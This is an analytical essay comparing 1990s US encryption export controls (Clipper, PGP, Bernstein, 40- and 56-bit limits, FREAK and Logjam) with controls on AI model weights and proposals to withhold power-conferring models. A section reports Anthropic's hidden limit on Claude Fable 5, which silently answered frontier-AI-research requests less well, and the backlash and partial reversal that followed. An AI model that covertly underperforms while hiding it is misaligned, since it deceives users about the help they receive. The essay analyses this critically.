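An *n*-bit encryption key is a number with 2^*n* possible values. An eavesdropper can try them all, so each extra bit doubles the work. Until the 1970s the NSA had a near-monopoly on cryptography, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study by a 16-member committee, most of whom had security clearances. Banks and other businesses later needed encryption too.

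US law treated most encryption products as munitions. A company needed the State Department's approval to export one, the department had no deadline for deciding, and no court could review the decision. The Commerce Department kept a separate list of goods with both civilian and military uses, and its rules were much easier on exporters. It had to decide on an application within 120 days and consider whether foreigners could already buy something equivalent.

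Under a 1992 deal between the software industry and the government, mass-market programs could move to the Commerce list if their keys were no longer than 40 bits and users could not alter the encryption. If a program exchanged those keys by public-key methods, the numbers used for that step could be at most 512 bits long. The National Research Council found no "specific analytical basis" for the 40-bit limit and thought it was most likely a political compromise. By contrast, Anthropic and OpenAI tie their thresholds to a described harm.

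The government also restricted the export of programs that contained no encryption but let users plug in their own. Open-weight models raise the same difficulty, since users can fine-tune them to add abilities that the developers left out.

### The public case and the intelligence interest

In April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with 80-bit keys. Two government agencies would each hold half of a spare key for every chip and hand the halves to investigators who had legal authority to listen. The White House warned that terrorists and drug dealers could otherwise use encryption to hide their communications. Few people bought the chip. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could forge the data field that investigators used to identify the right spare key. The checksum protecting the field had only 16 bits, so a forger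 needed about 65,000 tries.

Officials kept making the argument about crime after Clipper failed. In a November 1996 memorandum, the White House (1996) warned that encryption products used by "international criminal organizations" could threaten the safety of Americans. Government Executive's *Keys to the Code* (1997) quotes Ed Appel, a counterintelligence official at the National Security Council, as saying that with unbreakable encryption everywhere "it becomes impossible for law enforcement to function".

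But export controls could hinder criminals at home only indirectly. The administration's *Basic Principles of Current National Cryptography Policy* ruled out any restriction on domestic use, so an American drug dealer could legally use the strongest encryption available. However, the National Research Council found that many software companies that sold abroad also weakened the version they sold at home.

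The committee, which had spoken to senior officials, wrote that the "ultimate goal" of the controls was instead to keep strong cryptography away from "potential targets of signals intelligence", meaning the people and governments whose communications American agencies intercept. Intelligence officials accepted that they would gradually lose this access and wanted to delay the loss. Export licensing also let the government study new products in detail and influence what companies built. Early access to AI models now gives agencies a similar opportunity.

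The worry about crime was genuine, and the intelligence motive was not exactly secret, since the White House memorandum mentions national security and foreign policy as well as crime. But a rule against criminals would have had to apply inside the United States, whereas a rule to protect foreign intelligence gathering could cover only exports, as the actual rule did. This is fairly strong evidence that the intelligence interest determined the form of the control, whatever officials emphasised in public.

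### Zimmermann and Bernstein

Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released the encryption program PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) in 1991. Somebody posted it on the internet, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors began investigating Zimmermann in 1993 for exporting a munition without a licence. They closed the case in January 1996 without charging him or explaining why.

MIT Press published PGP's source code, the human-readable form of the program, as a book. The government controlled the export of that code on a disk but not in a printed book. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and turned it back into a working program. By then the control mostly inconvenienced anyone determined to have PGP.

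Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, with a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he challenged the rules in court. A federal judge ruled that source code is speech, which the First Amendment protects. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed by two votes to one that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before publishing. The panel objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline for decisions, and that applicants had no adequate review by a court.

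This victory was limited. The court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. The panel had also based its ruling on programmers' use of source code to explain ideas to one another, and it did not decide whether the same protection covers code that only a machine can read.

### The 1996 study and the executive order

The National Research Council's committee recommended that the government progressively relax export controls but not abolish them. It wanted companies to be able to easily export products with 56-bit keys. It thought widespread use of encryption was inevitable in the long run, because a government can slow the spread of products but can't contain knowledge.

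The committee heard opposite claims about whether the controls worked. Critics cited a survey that had found 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. Supporters replied that hardly anyone abroad used encryption and that much of the traffic the agencies intercepted was unencrypted. The committee thought each side was partly right. American companies made over half of the world's information technology sales, and few foreign companies offered general-purpose software with encryption built in, so the controls had slowed the use of encryption abroad. The controls could not affect major powers, which had their own unbreakable systems. The committee also pointed out that few Americans used encryption, although no law stopped them, so foreigners might not have been interested yet either.

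On November 15, 1996, President Clinton signed Executive Order 13026, the White House's *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996), which moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce list. The move should have helped exporters, because Commerce normally had to consider whether comparable products were available abroad, but the White House added that officials were "not required to issue licenses" on that ground. The order also stated that the government was controlling encryption software for what it could do, not for the information it contained, which answered Bernstein's argument about speech.

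The order was part of a wider plan to promote key recovery, a successor to Clipper in which a third party could give investigators a spare key. The Federal Register (1996) describes the plan as a worldwide system for managing keys. For two years, companies could export 56-bit encryption if they promised to develop key recovery products. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, objected in *President Takes First Steps Towards Clipper 3.1.1* (1996) that this would create a global surveillance mechanism without privacy safeguards. According to Government Executive, other critics said the policy would cost American computer companies billions of dollars in sales, since they earned 50 to 60% of their revenue from exports.

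### Forty bits, fifty-six bits

A 56-bit key has 16 more bits than a 40-bit key, so an attacker has to make 2^16, or 65,536, times as many trials. In January 1996 an MIT student broke a 40-bit key on a single graphics computer that cost $83,000. At about 830,000 keys a second, the computer would have needed 15 days to try every 40-bit key and about 2,700 years to try every 56-bit key.

In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine it had built for less than $250,000. The machine tested about 90 billion keys a second, so it could try all the 56-bit keys in about nine days and all the 40-bit keys in about 12 seconds.

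| Year | What companies could readily export for general use | What outsiders had publicly broken |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 40-bit keys | – |
| 1995 | 40-bit keys | A 40-bit key, in 8 days on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers |
| 1996 | 40-bit keys | A 40-bit key, in 8 days on one computer |
| 1997 | 56-bit keys, for companies that promised key recovery | A 56-bit key, in about three months with thousands of volunteers' computers |
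| 1998 | 56-bit keys, after a review | A 56-bit key, in 56 hours on one purpose-built machine |
| 2000 | Keys of any length, after a review | – |

If the number of trials a dollar can buy doubles every *h* years, *b* extra bits protect a message for *b* × *h* more years. With a doubling every 18 months, 16 extra bits should have added 24 years of protection. The 1998 machine was over 100,000 times as fast as the student's computer for about three times the price, so a dollar bought roughly 36,000 times as many trials, or about 15 doublings in two and a half years. Ordinary progress in computing explains only one or two of these doublings. Most of the gain came from using chips designed only to break this kind of encryption, which the NSA could have built much earlier.

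The limit was therefore a poor compromise for ordinary users by the time the government raised it. In September 1998, two months after the foundation's demonstration, the government announced that it would relax controls on 56-bit products generally. A year later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, it announced that companies could export encryption of any key length, after a technical review, to most customers outside countries it classed as terrorist. The new rules, which took effect in January 2000, also let people post source code publicly without waiting for a review if they notified the government. Industry, Congress and the courts had all been pushing for looser controls, so it is hard to say how much Bernstein's case contributed.

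### FREAK and Logjam

When a browser connects to a website, the two first agree on an encryption method. In the 1990s, the law required weak encryption in exported software, so software makers added "export-grade" options that let foreign customers connect. Many never removed these options after the requirement ended.

In March 2015 researchers disclosed a flaw called FREAK. An attacker on the network could alter a browser's opening message so that the website offered an export-grade 512-bit key, which some browsers accepted even though they had asked for a stronger one. By then, breaking such a key took several hours and about $100 of rented computing. One group found that about 36% of the encrypted websites it tested were vulnerable.

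Logjam, which researchers disclosed two months later, used a similar trick against another way of exchanging keys. They spent a week on calculations for a single 512-bit number that 82% of the vulnerable servers shared. After that they could break each connection in about a minute, which exposed 7% of the million most popular websites. The 512-bit limit came from the 1992 deal, and it was still putting Americans at risk 15 years after the government dropped it.

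### How far the comparison holds for weights

In *The Crypto Wars Are Back*, the security company Corgea argues that the encryption controls collapsed because "the only people who obey the rule" were those who least needed stopping, and it expects the same of controls on AI models. The comparison partly holds, since a government can again defend a restriction by pointing to criminals while also protecting a strategic advantage, and developers abroad can again ignore the restriction.

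The motives for AI export controls are less hidden than those for the 1990s encryption controls. Sullivan called for the largest possible lead in chips. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued in November, lists weapons of mass destruction, conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation together as reasons to limit foreign access to computing power. Cremean (2026) likewise presents AI exports as a matter of both military and economic power. An outsider still can't tell whether the controls would continue if either the military or the economic reason disappeared. The encryption controls suggest testing whether a rule applies to the people it is supposed to stop or mainly to foreign rivals.

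Foreign competition is a bigger obstacle to American controls now than it was in the 1990s. In 1996 foreign companies had not yet filled the gap that American controls left, so a purely American rule could slow the whole market. In December 2026 the best open-weight model is Chinese. An American ban on open release would stop Amazon and Meta from publishing models, but China's Moonshot could continue, so the ban would mostly change which country supplies the counterweight.

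Another difference is that encryption mainly protects people. It makes a criminal harder to catch but doesn't give him a weapon, so the government risked relatively little by letting it spread. A model that could guide a novice through making a virus would be dangerous in itself, so the success of open encryption is poor evidence that publishing such a model would turn out well. It is better evidence about models that find software flaws, because defenders need them too, although these models also help attackers directly.

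Encryption software also takes few resources to produce. Zimmermann wrote the first version of PGP largely by himself, and the National Research Council estimated that a company could add encryption to a product within several months to a year. A leading AI model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so a government has to influence at most a few dozen developers rather than every competent programmer. PGP ran on an ordinary personal computer, but a large model needs expensive chips for both training and widespread use. A government can count and restrict these chips as it never could personal computers.

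The encryption controls had an effect before they eventually failed. About eight years passed between the 40-bit deal and the liberalisation, and the committee thought the controls had a "nontrivial impact" on worldwide use. Those eight years made little difference to the final outcome for encryption, but for AI a delay of even two years could matter greatly if the frontier reached decisive advantage, *P*, in that time. Controls on weights could fail in the long run and still remove the counterweight when people needed it most.

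A program limited by law to 40-bit keys worked as well in 1998 as in 1992, but it no longer protected anyone because attackers' machines had improved. An open model held just below a misuse threshold would likewise become less useful against a company with a frontier model, though a hospital could still use it to keep records. Better algorithms would also weaken a threshold based on training computation. If they triple what each operation achieves every year, as in the earlier example, a developer can match this year's model in two years with a ninth of the computation, and the threshold would let through models as capable as those it used to catch.

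### Published weights under export law

US export rules now mostly exclude published software. A program counts as published once its developer has made it available to the public without restricting further distribution, and anyone may then send it abroad without a licence. Encryption is a partial exception, because developers must still notify the government about public source code that uses non-standard cryptography.

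The exclusion for published material also applied to export controls on AI weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which created an export classification, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the website LessWrong, notes that the classification did not apply to any "published" model. The Bureau of Industry and Security described the control as covering only certain advanced closed-weight models.

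According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a company could not send the weights of a covered model to China at all. But if it published the same weights for everyone, Chinese users could download them legally. The rule therefore restricted private transfers to one customer more than release to the whole world, though few companies would give away their best model to avoid a licence requirement.

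The government never enforced the rule and formally rescinded most of it on November 19, 2026, including the classification for weights (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The government can still require a licence by writing to a company directly, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026. That order concerned hosted models, and according to Harvard Law Review, it is unsettled whether a hosted model's reply is an export.

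Congress or the Commerce Department could remove the exclusion for weights, but the new rule would face Bernstein's argument again. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. This fits the reasoning in Bernstein's case, since programmers learn from reading source code and nobody reads billions of weights that way. The paper nonetheless classifies limits on open release as a prior restraint. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) finds it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system. This seems sensible, because a short deadline for decisions, narrow grounds for refusal and a right of appeal would answer most of the Ninth Circuit panel's objections and make it harder for officials to use a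 misuse rule for some other purpose.

A law that survived in court would still be hard to enforce. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that the government should ban open models that fail a safety review, but quotes the journalist Tony Peng's warning that published weights are "shared globally in minutes". A Just Security article predicts that export controls on open models would be porous and recommends basing each model's form of release on its risks instead.

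*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. PGP supports the first claim. The second is more plausible for AI than it was for encryption, because a government can act before publication by restricting the chips that developers need to train the next model.

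The November rule does this for rented chips. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that provides Chinese companies with more computing power than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 40% of their top speed, that many chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. Chinese developers can still use chips at home, so the rule won't stop them from training large models, but it could slow them down. Since they publish the strongest open models, a delay would increase *L* for everyone who relies on those models, including companies in countries allied with the United States. This would happen even if the delayed models were of no use to a terrorist.

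## Proposals to withhold weights because they confer power

Misuse thresholds can miss a model that makes its holder powerful. An obvious remedy is to withhold such a model's weights explicitly because of the power it confers. In the earlier scheme, this would make *P* a limit, so open models would stop just short of the level that confers power, even if no misuse threshold stopped them. Supporters may want to keep power from a particular rival, or they may think that nobody should have so much. A rule that achieves one of these aims can easily fail to achieve the other.

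### Whom the proposals would keep out

Some proposals aim to keep weights from rival states. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence would give its holder a decisive military advantage. He wanted AI companies to protect their weights and research secrets from Chinese spies, which he thought they were failing to do. His argument doesn't depend on terrorists or criminals. It concerns theft, but it also rules out open release, because a rival could download the model.

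Other proposals would keep automated AI research within the companies that develop it. Anthropic warned in February 2026 that automated research under human control "could disrupt the balance of power both within and between nations". It recommends strong security for the weights to the whole industry. This helps protect the balance between nations but does much less to protect the balance within one, because it leaves the model with a company that may already be very powerful in its own country.

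A developer could also keep open models a set time behind the frontier. Moonshot came close to this when it noted that its open model was at least three months behind public closed ones, although its concern was hacking. Such a delay could preserve the leader's advantage or limit how long it lasts, depending on whether anyone can extend the delay.

Others propose the reverse, which is to widen access when anyone's lead grows too large. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, suggested that the company with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else gets access to it. Davidson and colleagues, in their work on coups, similarly want several independent parties to share the strongest capabilities, so that no small group has them to itself.

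American competition law offers a precedent for forced sharing. In 1949 the government sued AT&T, which dominated the country's telephone system. The company settled in 1956 by agreeing to license nearly 8,000 existing patents, mostly free of charge. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) found in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* that other companies then built more on AT&T's inventions, but not in telephone equipment, where AT&T could still shut them out. A developer that had to share its weights but kept most of the chips might likewise give up little power. The AT&T case also took seven years to settle, which is a very long time in AI.

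### The hidden limit on Claude Fable 5

The closest real case to withholding a model because it confers power began on June 9, 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. The launch announcement described filters for cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and distillation. When a filter flagged a request, the weaker Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice.

Page 13 of the 319-page system card described a further restriction, on requests aimed at developing frontier models, such as building the systems that train a large model or designing AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less well than it could, and the user wouldn't know. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, by the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert, quotes the methods Anthropic had in mind: altering the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity or fine-tuning a small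 part of the model.

Anthropic estimated that this restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes its further estimate that the effect would be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The restriction could still be severe for those organisations. If they made up 0.1% of customers and each sent as many requests as the average customer, it would affect about 30% of their requests. If they each sent ten times as many, it would affect about 3%.

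Anthropic said it worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally dangerous models without equally good safeguards. It admitted it didn't know how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to build competing models, but the developers it worried about most were also the most willing to ignore those terms.

Anthropic had been more ambivalent about slowing AI down in February, when it wrote that faster development leaves less time for safety research and regulation but could also preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian governments. It also suggested that a slower path might worsen imbalances of power, because advanced AI would arrive when chips were more plentiful and could then accelerate faster. These arguments concern the pace of the whole industry, so they give only limited support to slowing everyone except Anthropic.

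Anthropic's threshold for automated research didn't trigger the restriction either, because the company judged the model behind Fable 5 to be well below that threshold, despite extensive internal use. That judgment is consistent with the restriction, since a model can speed up research long before it replaces a researcher. But Anthropic therefore limited a power-relevant capability without publishing any level at which the limit would begin or end.

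### The reaction and the reversal

Critics objected both to the secrecy and to the restriction itself. Lambert objected mainly to the secrecy. He called a model that becomes less intelligent without telling him "categorically misaligned AI" and wrote that he could no longer trust Fable 5 for his own work on models. He could accept the visible filters for hacking and biology, but this restriction seemed to him more about protecting Anthropic's competitive position.

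Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the policy "secret sabotage". Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that he thought it greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety "has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, argued that concentrating these capabilities slows science and is bad for humanity overall. Howard pointed out that Anthropic was still allowing itself to use its best model for frontier research, so the frontier would advance and the imbalance of power would grow.

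The day after the launch, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would end the secrecy. It promised that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8 or, if they came through the API, return a reason for the refusal. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation for its original choice. Anthropic said that a visible filter takes time to build because people can probe it for weak points, so it has to be robust. It said a hidden filter could be narrower and ready sooner, with very few false alarms.

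That is a reasonable technical argument, but it applies at least as well to hacking and biology, where Anthropic had used visible filters from the start. Hiding the filter also made it harder for users to report mistakes. Lambert welcomed the quick change but thought it didn't fully restore trust. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

Anthropic kept the restriction for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, according to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page updated in September or later. The restricted tasks include training across many machines, designing AI chips and writing low-level code for certain non-standard chips. Anthropic charges customers for requests it refuses on this ground, even if the model has not yet written anything, to discourage people from probing the filter.

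This limited the use of a model whose weights Anthropic was already keeping private, so the company didn't have to decide whether to publish them. Its reasoning would rule out publication, though, because anyone with the weights could run the model without the filter. Withholding weights is a much broader restriction than filtering. The filter leaves more than 99.9% of requests alone, whereas withholding the weights prevents people from running the model on their own hardware for any purpose.

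### Three reasons for one filter

Anthropic has given different reasons for the restriction in different places. In *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a spokesperson said that the United States and its allies have an edge in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and that Claude should not help erode it. This reason is the closest to an explicit argument about power. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for programmers, cites only the commercial terms, which restrict developing competing models.

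Each reason would justify restricting a different group of people.

| Reason | Whom it would justify restricting |
|---|---|
| Others may build dangerous models with weaker safeguards | Developers with weak safeguards |
| The US and its allies should keep their edge in chips and software | Developers and chip makers in rival states |
| Customers may not build competing models | Every competitor |

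The encryption controls of the 1990s suggest checking whether a rule applies to the people it is meant to stop. Anthropic's filter screens by task, not by user, so it blocks an American developer with excellent safeguards as readily as a Chinese chip designer. This fits the commercial reason best. In one section of the system card, Anthropic calls the measures "competitive use safeguards".

But this doesn't prove that the other reasons were insincere. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality and can't easily inspect a customer's safety practices, so a task-based filter may have been the only kind it could build quickly. The limit on code for non-standard chips also fits the national security reason well, since the spokesperson's example was optimising chips made by adversaries. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* read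 the original paragraph as mainly about rivals, especially in China. The motives favour the same restrictions here, so outsiders can't tell which mattered most.

### Why withholding power may defeat itself

Howard's complaint is a version of the central objection to any rule of this kind, which has four steps:

1. A model that confers power benefits whoever can use it without restriction.
2. If its developer withholds it from everyone else, only the developer can use it that way.
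3. Power depends at least partly on a lead over others, so the developer gains power by withholding the model while continuing to use it.
4. The developer decides whether the model is powerful enough to withhold, and benefits if it decides that it is.

A rule meant to prevent a dangerous concentration of power would then create one, and the company applying the rule would benefit from it.

Misuse thresholds have less of this problem. A company has no use for instructions for making a nerve agent, and keeping them to itself reduces the number of people who could misuse them from perhaps thousands to a few employees. But a company that withholds a capability that confers power might abuse that capability itself. Hacking is in between, because a software flaw that a company keeps from criminals may still be valuable to its government.

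The second step is too strong when several developers are equally capable, as Anthropic and OpenAI roughly are, though everyone else would still fall behind them. The objection also doesn't show that publishing is better, since published weights might help an authoritarian ruler more than his opponents. It does show that withholding always favours whoever keeps the model, so withholding isn't a neutral precaution.

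### Outside judges

One reply is to have someone other than the developer decide whether to release the weights. This addresses the fourth step but not the third, because if an honest judge decides that a model should stay private, the company that made it still has it.

It is also hard to find a judge with no stake in the answer. The US government acted as an outside judge when it forced Fable 5 offline in June 2026, and it gained earlier access to Anthropic's models as a result of that dispute. It might judge fairly whether an American company has too much power over Americans, but it would be a poor judge of whether the United States has too much power over other countries. METR has less to gain and has told Anthropic that one of its risk arguments was inadequate, but it can't order a company to publish a model or stop using one.

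A judge would also need a standard. After the June dispute, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. The scale rates a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it requires and how easily others could find it. A scale for power could measure how far a model is ahead of the best open one, how many kinds of work it can do and how soon rivals could match it. Companies have good reason to cooperate on jailbreaks, because a serious attack would hurt them all, but a scale for power would mostly restrict whichever company was ahead, and that company also has the best data.

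### Shared control

Several parties could hold a model jointly, so that none of them could use it alone. For example, a developer could encrypt the weights and divide the key among five holders, so that any three together could unlock the weights. If each holder independently had a 10% chance of being willing to abuse the model, the chance that at least three were willing would be about 0.9%.

The chances probably aren't independent, though. Five companies or five allied governments may distrust one another and still agree to exclude outsiders. Joint control therefore protects the holders from each other better than it protects everyone else. A group that included poorer countries, or organisations that represent the public, would protect outsiders better but be slower to agree on anything. Splitting the key also works only if nobody secretly keeps a complete copy of the unencrypted weights,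 including the developer, who had one to begin with.

Sharing is difficult to start when someone already has a lead. In June 1946, Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed. The leader in AI would also have to choose when to give up its advantage, and its rivals would have the same reason to doubt that it ever would.

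### Time limits

A developer could instead promise to publish the weights after a fixed period. Its lead would then end by default, and anyone who wanted to prolong it would have to argue for an extension. The promise would do little to limit the lead if the developer could grant the extension itself.

The period must also be shorter than the time the holder needs to turn its lead into an advantage rivals can't reverse. If that takes 24 months, an 18-month limit gives rivals the model six months before the advantage becomes irreversible. If AI speeds up the holder's work so that it needs only 12 months, the same limit comes six months too late. A limit based on how far the frontier has moved would work better than a fixed number of months when the pace changes.

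A more immediate difficulty is that, under Anthropic's and OpenAI's current rules, a model strong enough to raise concerns about power would very probably also cross the misuse threshold for known weapons. The developer couldn't publish the weights when the withholding period ended unless filtering had removed the model's dangerous knowledge of biology or society had become much better at coping with such models.

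Helen Toner, a policy researcher at CSET and former member of OpenAI's board, thinks such preparation is the best use of a delay. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she argues that a capability becomes much cheaper to reproduce after the first developer reaches it. If better algorithms cut the cost to a third each year, a model that cost $300 million to train would cost about $3.7 million after four years. A government trying to stop the spread would have to restrict more and more people, by increasingly intrusive means. Toner would accept that the capability will spread and use the time before it does (the "adaptation buffer") to make society more resilient.

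The time has fairly clear uses against misuse. Software makers can fix flaws, and companies that sell DNA can screen their orders. Toner's approach also avoids much of the self-defeat objection, because it doesn't require anyone to hold on to the capability permanently.

Delaying the release of weights to give society time to prepare is harder to apply to power than to misuse. A parliament could use the delay to require that human officials approve every arrest or cancelled licence, which would help against a minister who wants to replace his clerks with AI. Businesses could get ready to use the open model when it arrives. These measures work against a fixed level of capability, but they do less about a lead, because by the time everyone has adapted to one model, the leader has a better one. And if the government is the party gaining power, it has little reason to prepare society to resist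 that.

### Binding the holder as well

The most direct reply is to restrict the developer along with everyone else. If no one may use a model for AI research, withholding it doesn't increase anybody's lead. Howard goes further and would restrict only the leader. He claims that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing. This isn't quite right, since a rival could use the leader's model to overtake the leader.

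Suppose developers gain two units of capability a month with the best model and one without it, and the leader starts six units ahead of its nearest rival.

| Who may use the best model for AI research | Pace of the frontier | Leader's advantage after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2 units a month | 6 units |
| Only the leader | 2 units a month | 12 units |
| Nobody | 1 unit a month | 6 units |
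| Everyone except the leader | 1 unit a month | None |

Under Howard's rule, the rival catches up after six months. If the two then take turns in the lead, the rule slows each of them about half the time, and the frontier advances by about 1.5 units a month. That is slower than if everyone could use the best model, but nobody gets far ahead. Anthropic's restriction on Fable 5 resembles the second row, although its rivals have strong models of their own and lose much less than the table shows. As Howard argues, the restriction increases the leading company's lead without slowing the frontier.

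Howard's rule requires the leader to give others access to its model, but not to its weights. The leader could therefore keep its filters for biology and hacking while removing the one for AI research. This is an advantage over publishing the weights. However, customers would depend on the leader to keep serving them, and a dangerous lab would get the same help as a careful one.

Anthropic already accepts a limited duty of this kind by promising to delay its own work in some cases where it is far ahead. But the company judges for itself whether it is far ahead, and the delay can end even if its lead has not shrunk.

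A stricter rule would be hard to enforce. Howard refers to the top-ranked model, and a company can keep a model out of the rankings by not releasing it, as Anthropic did with Model 2. An inspector would have to see what staff use unreleased models for and how much computing power each project gets. METR saw some of this at Anthropic, but only what the company allowed it to see.
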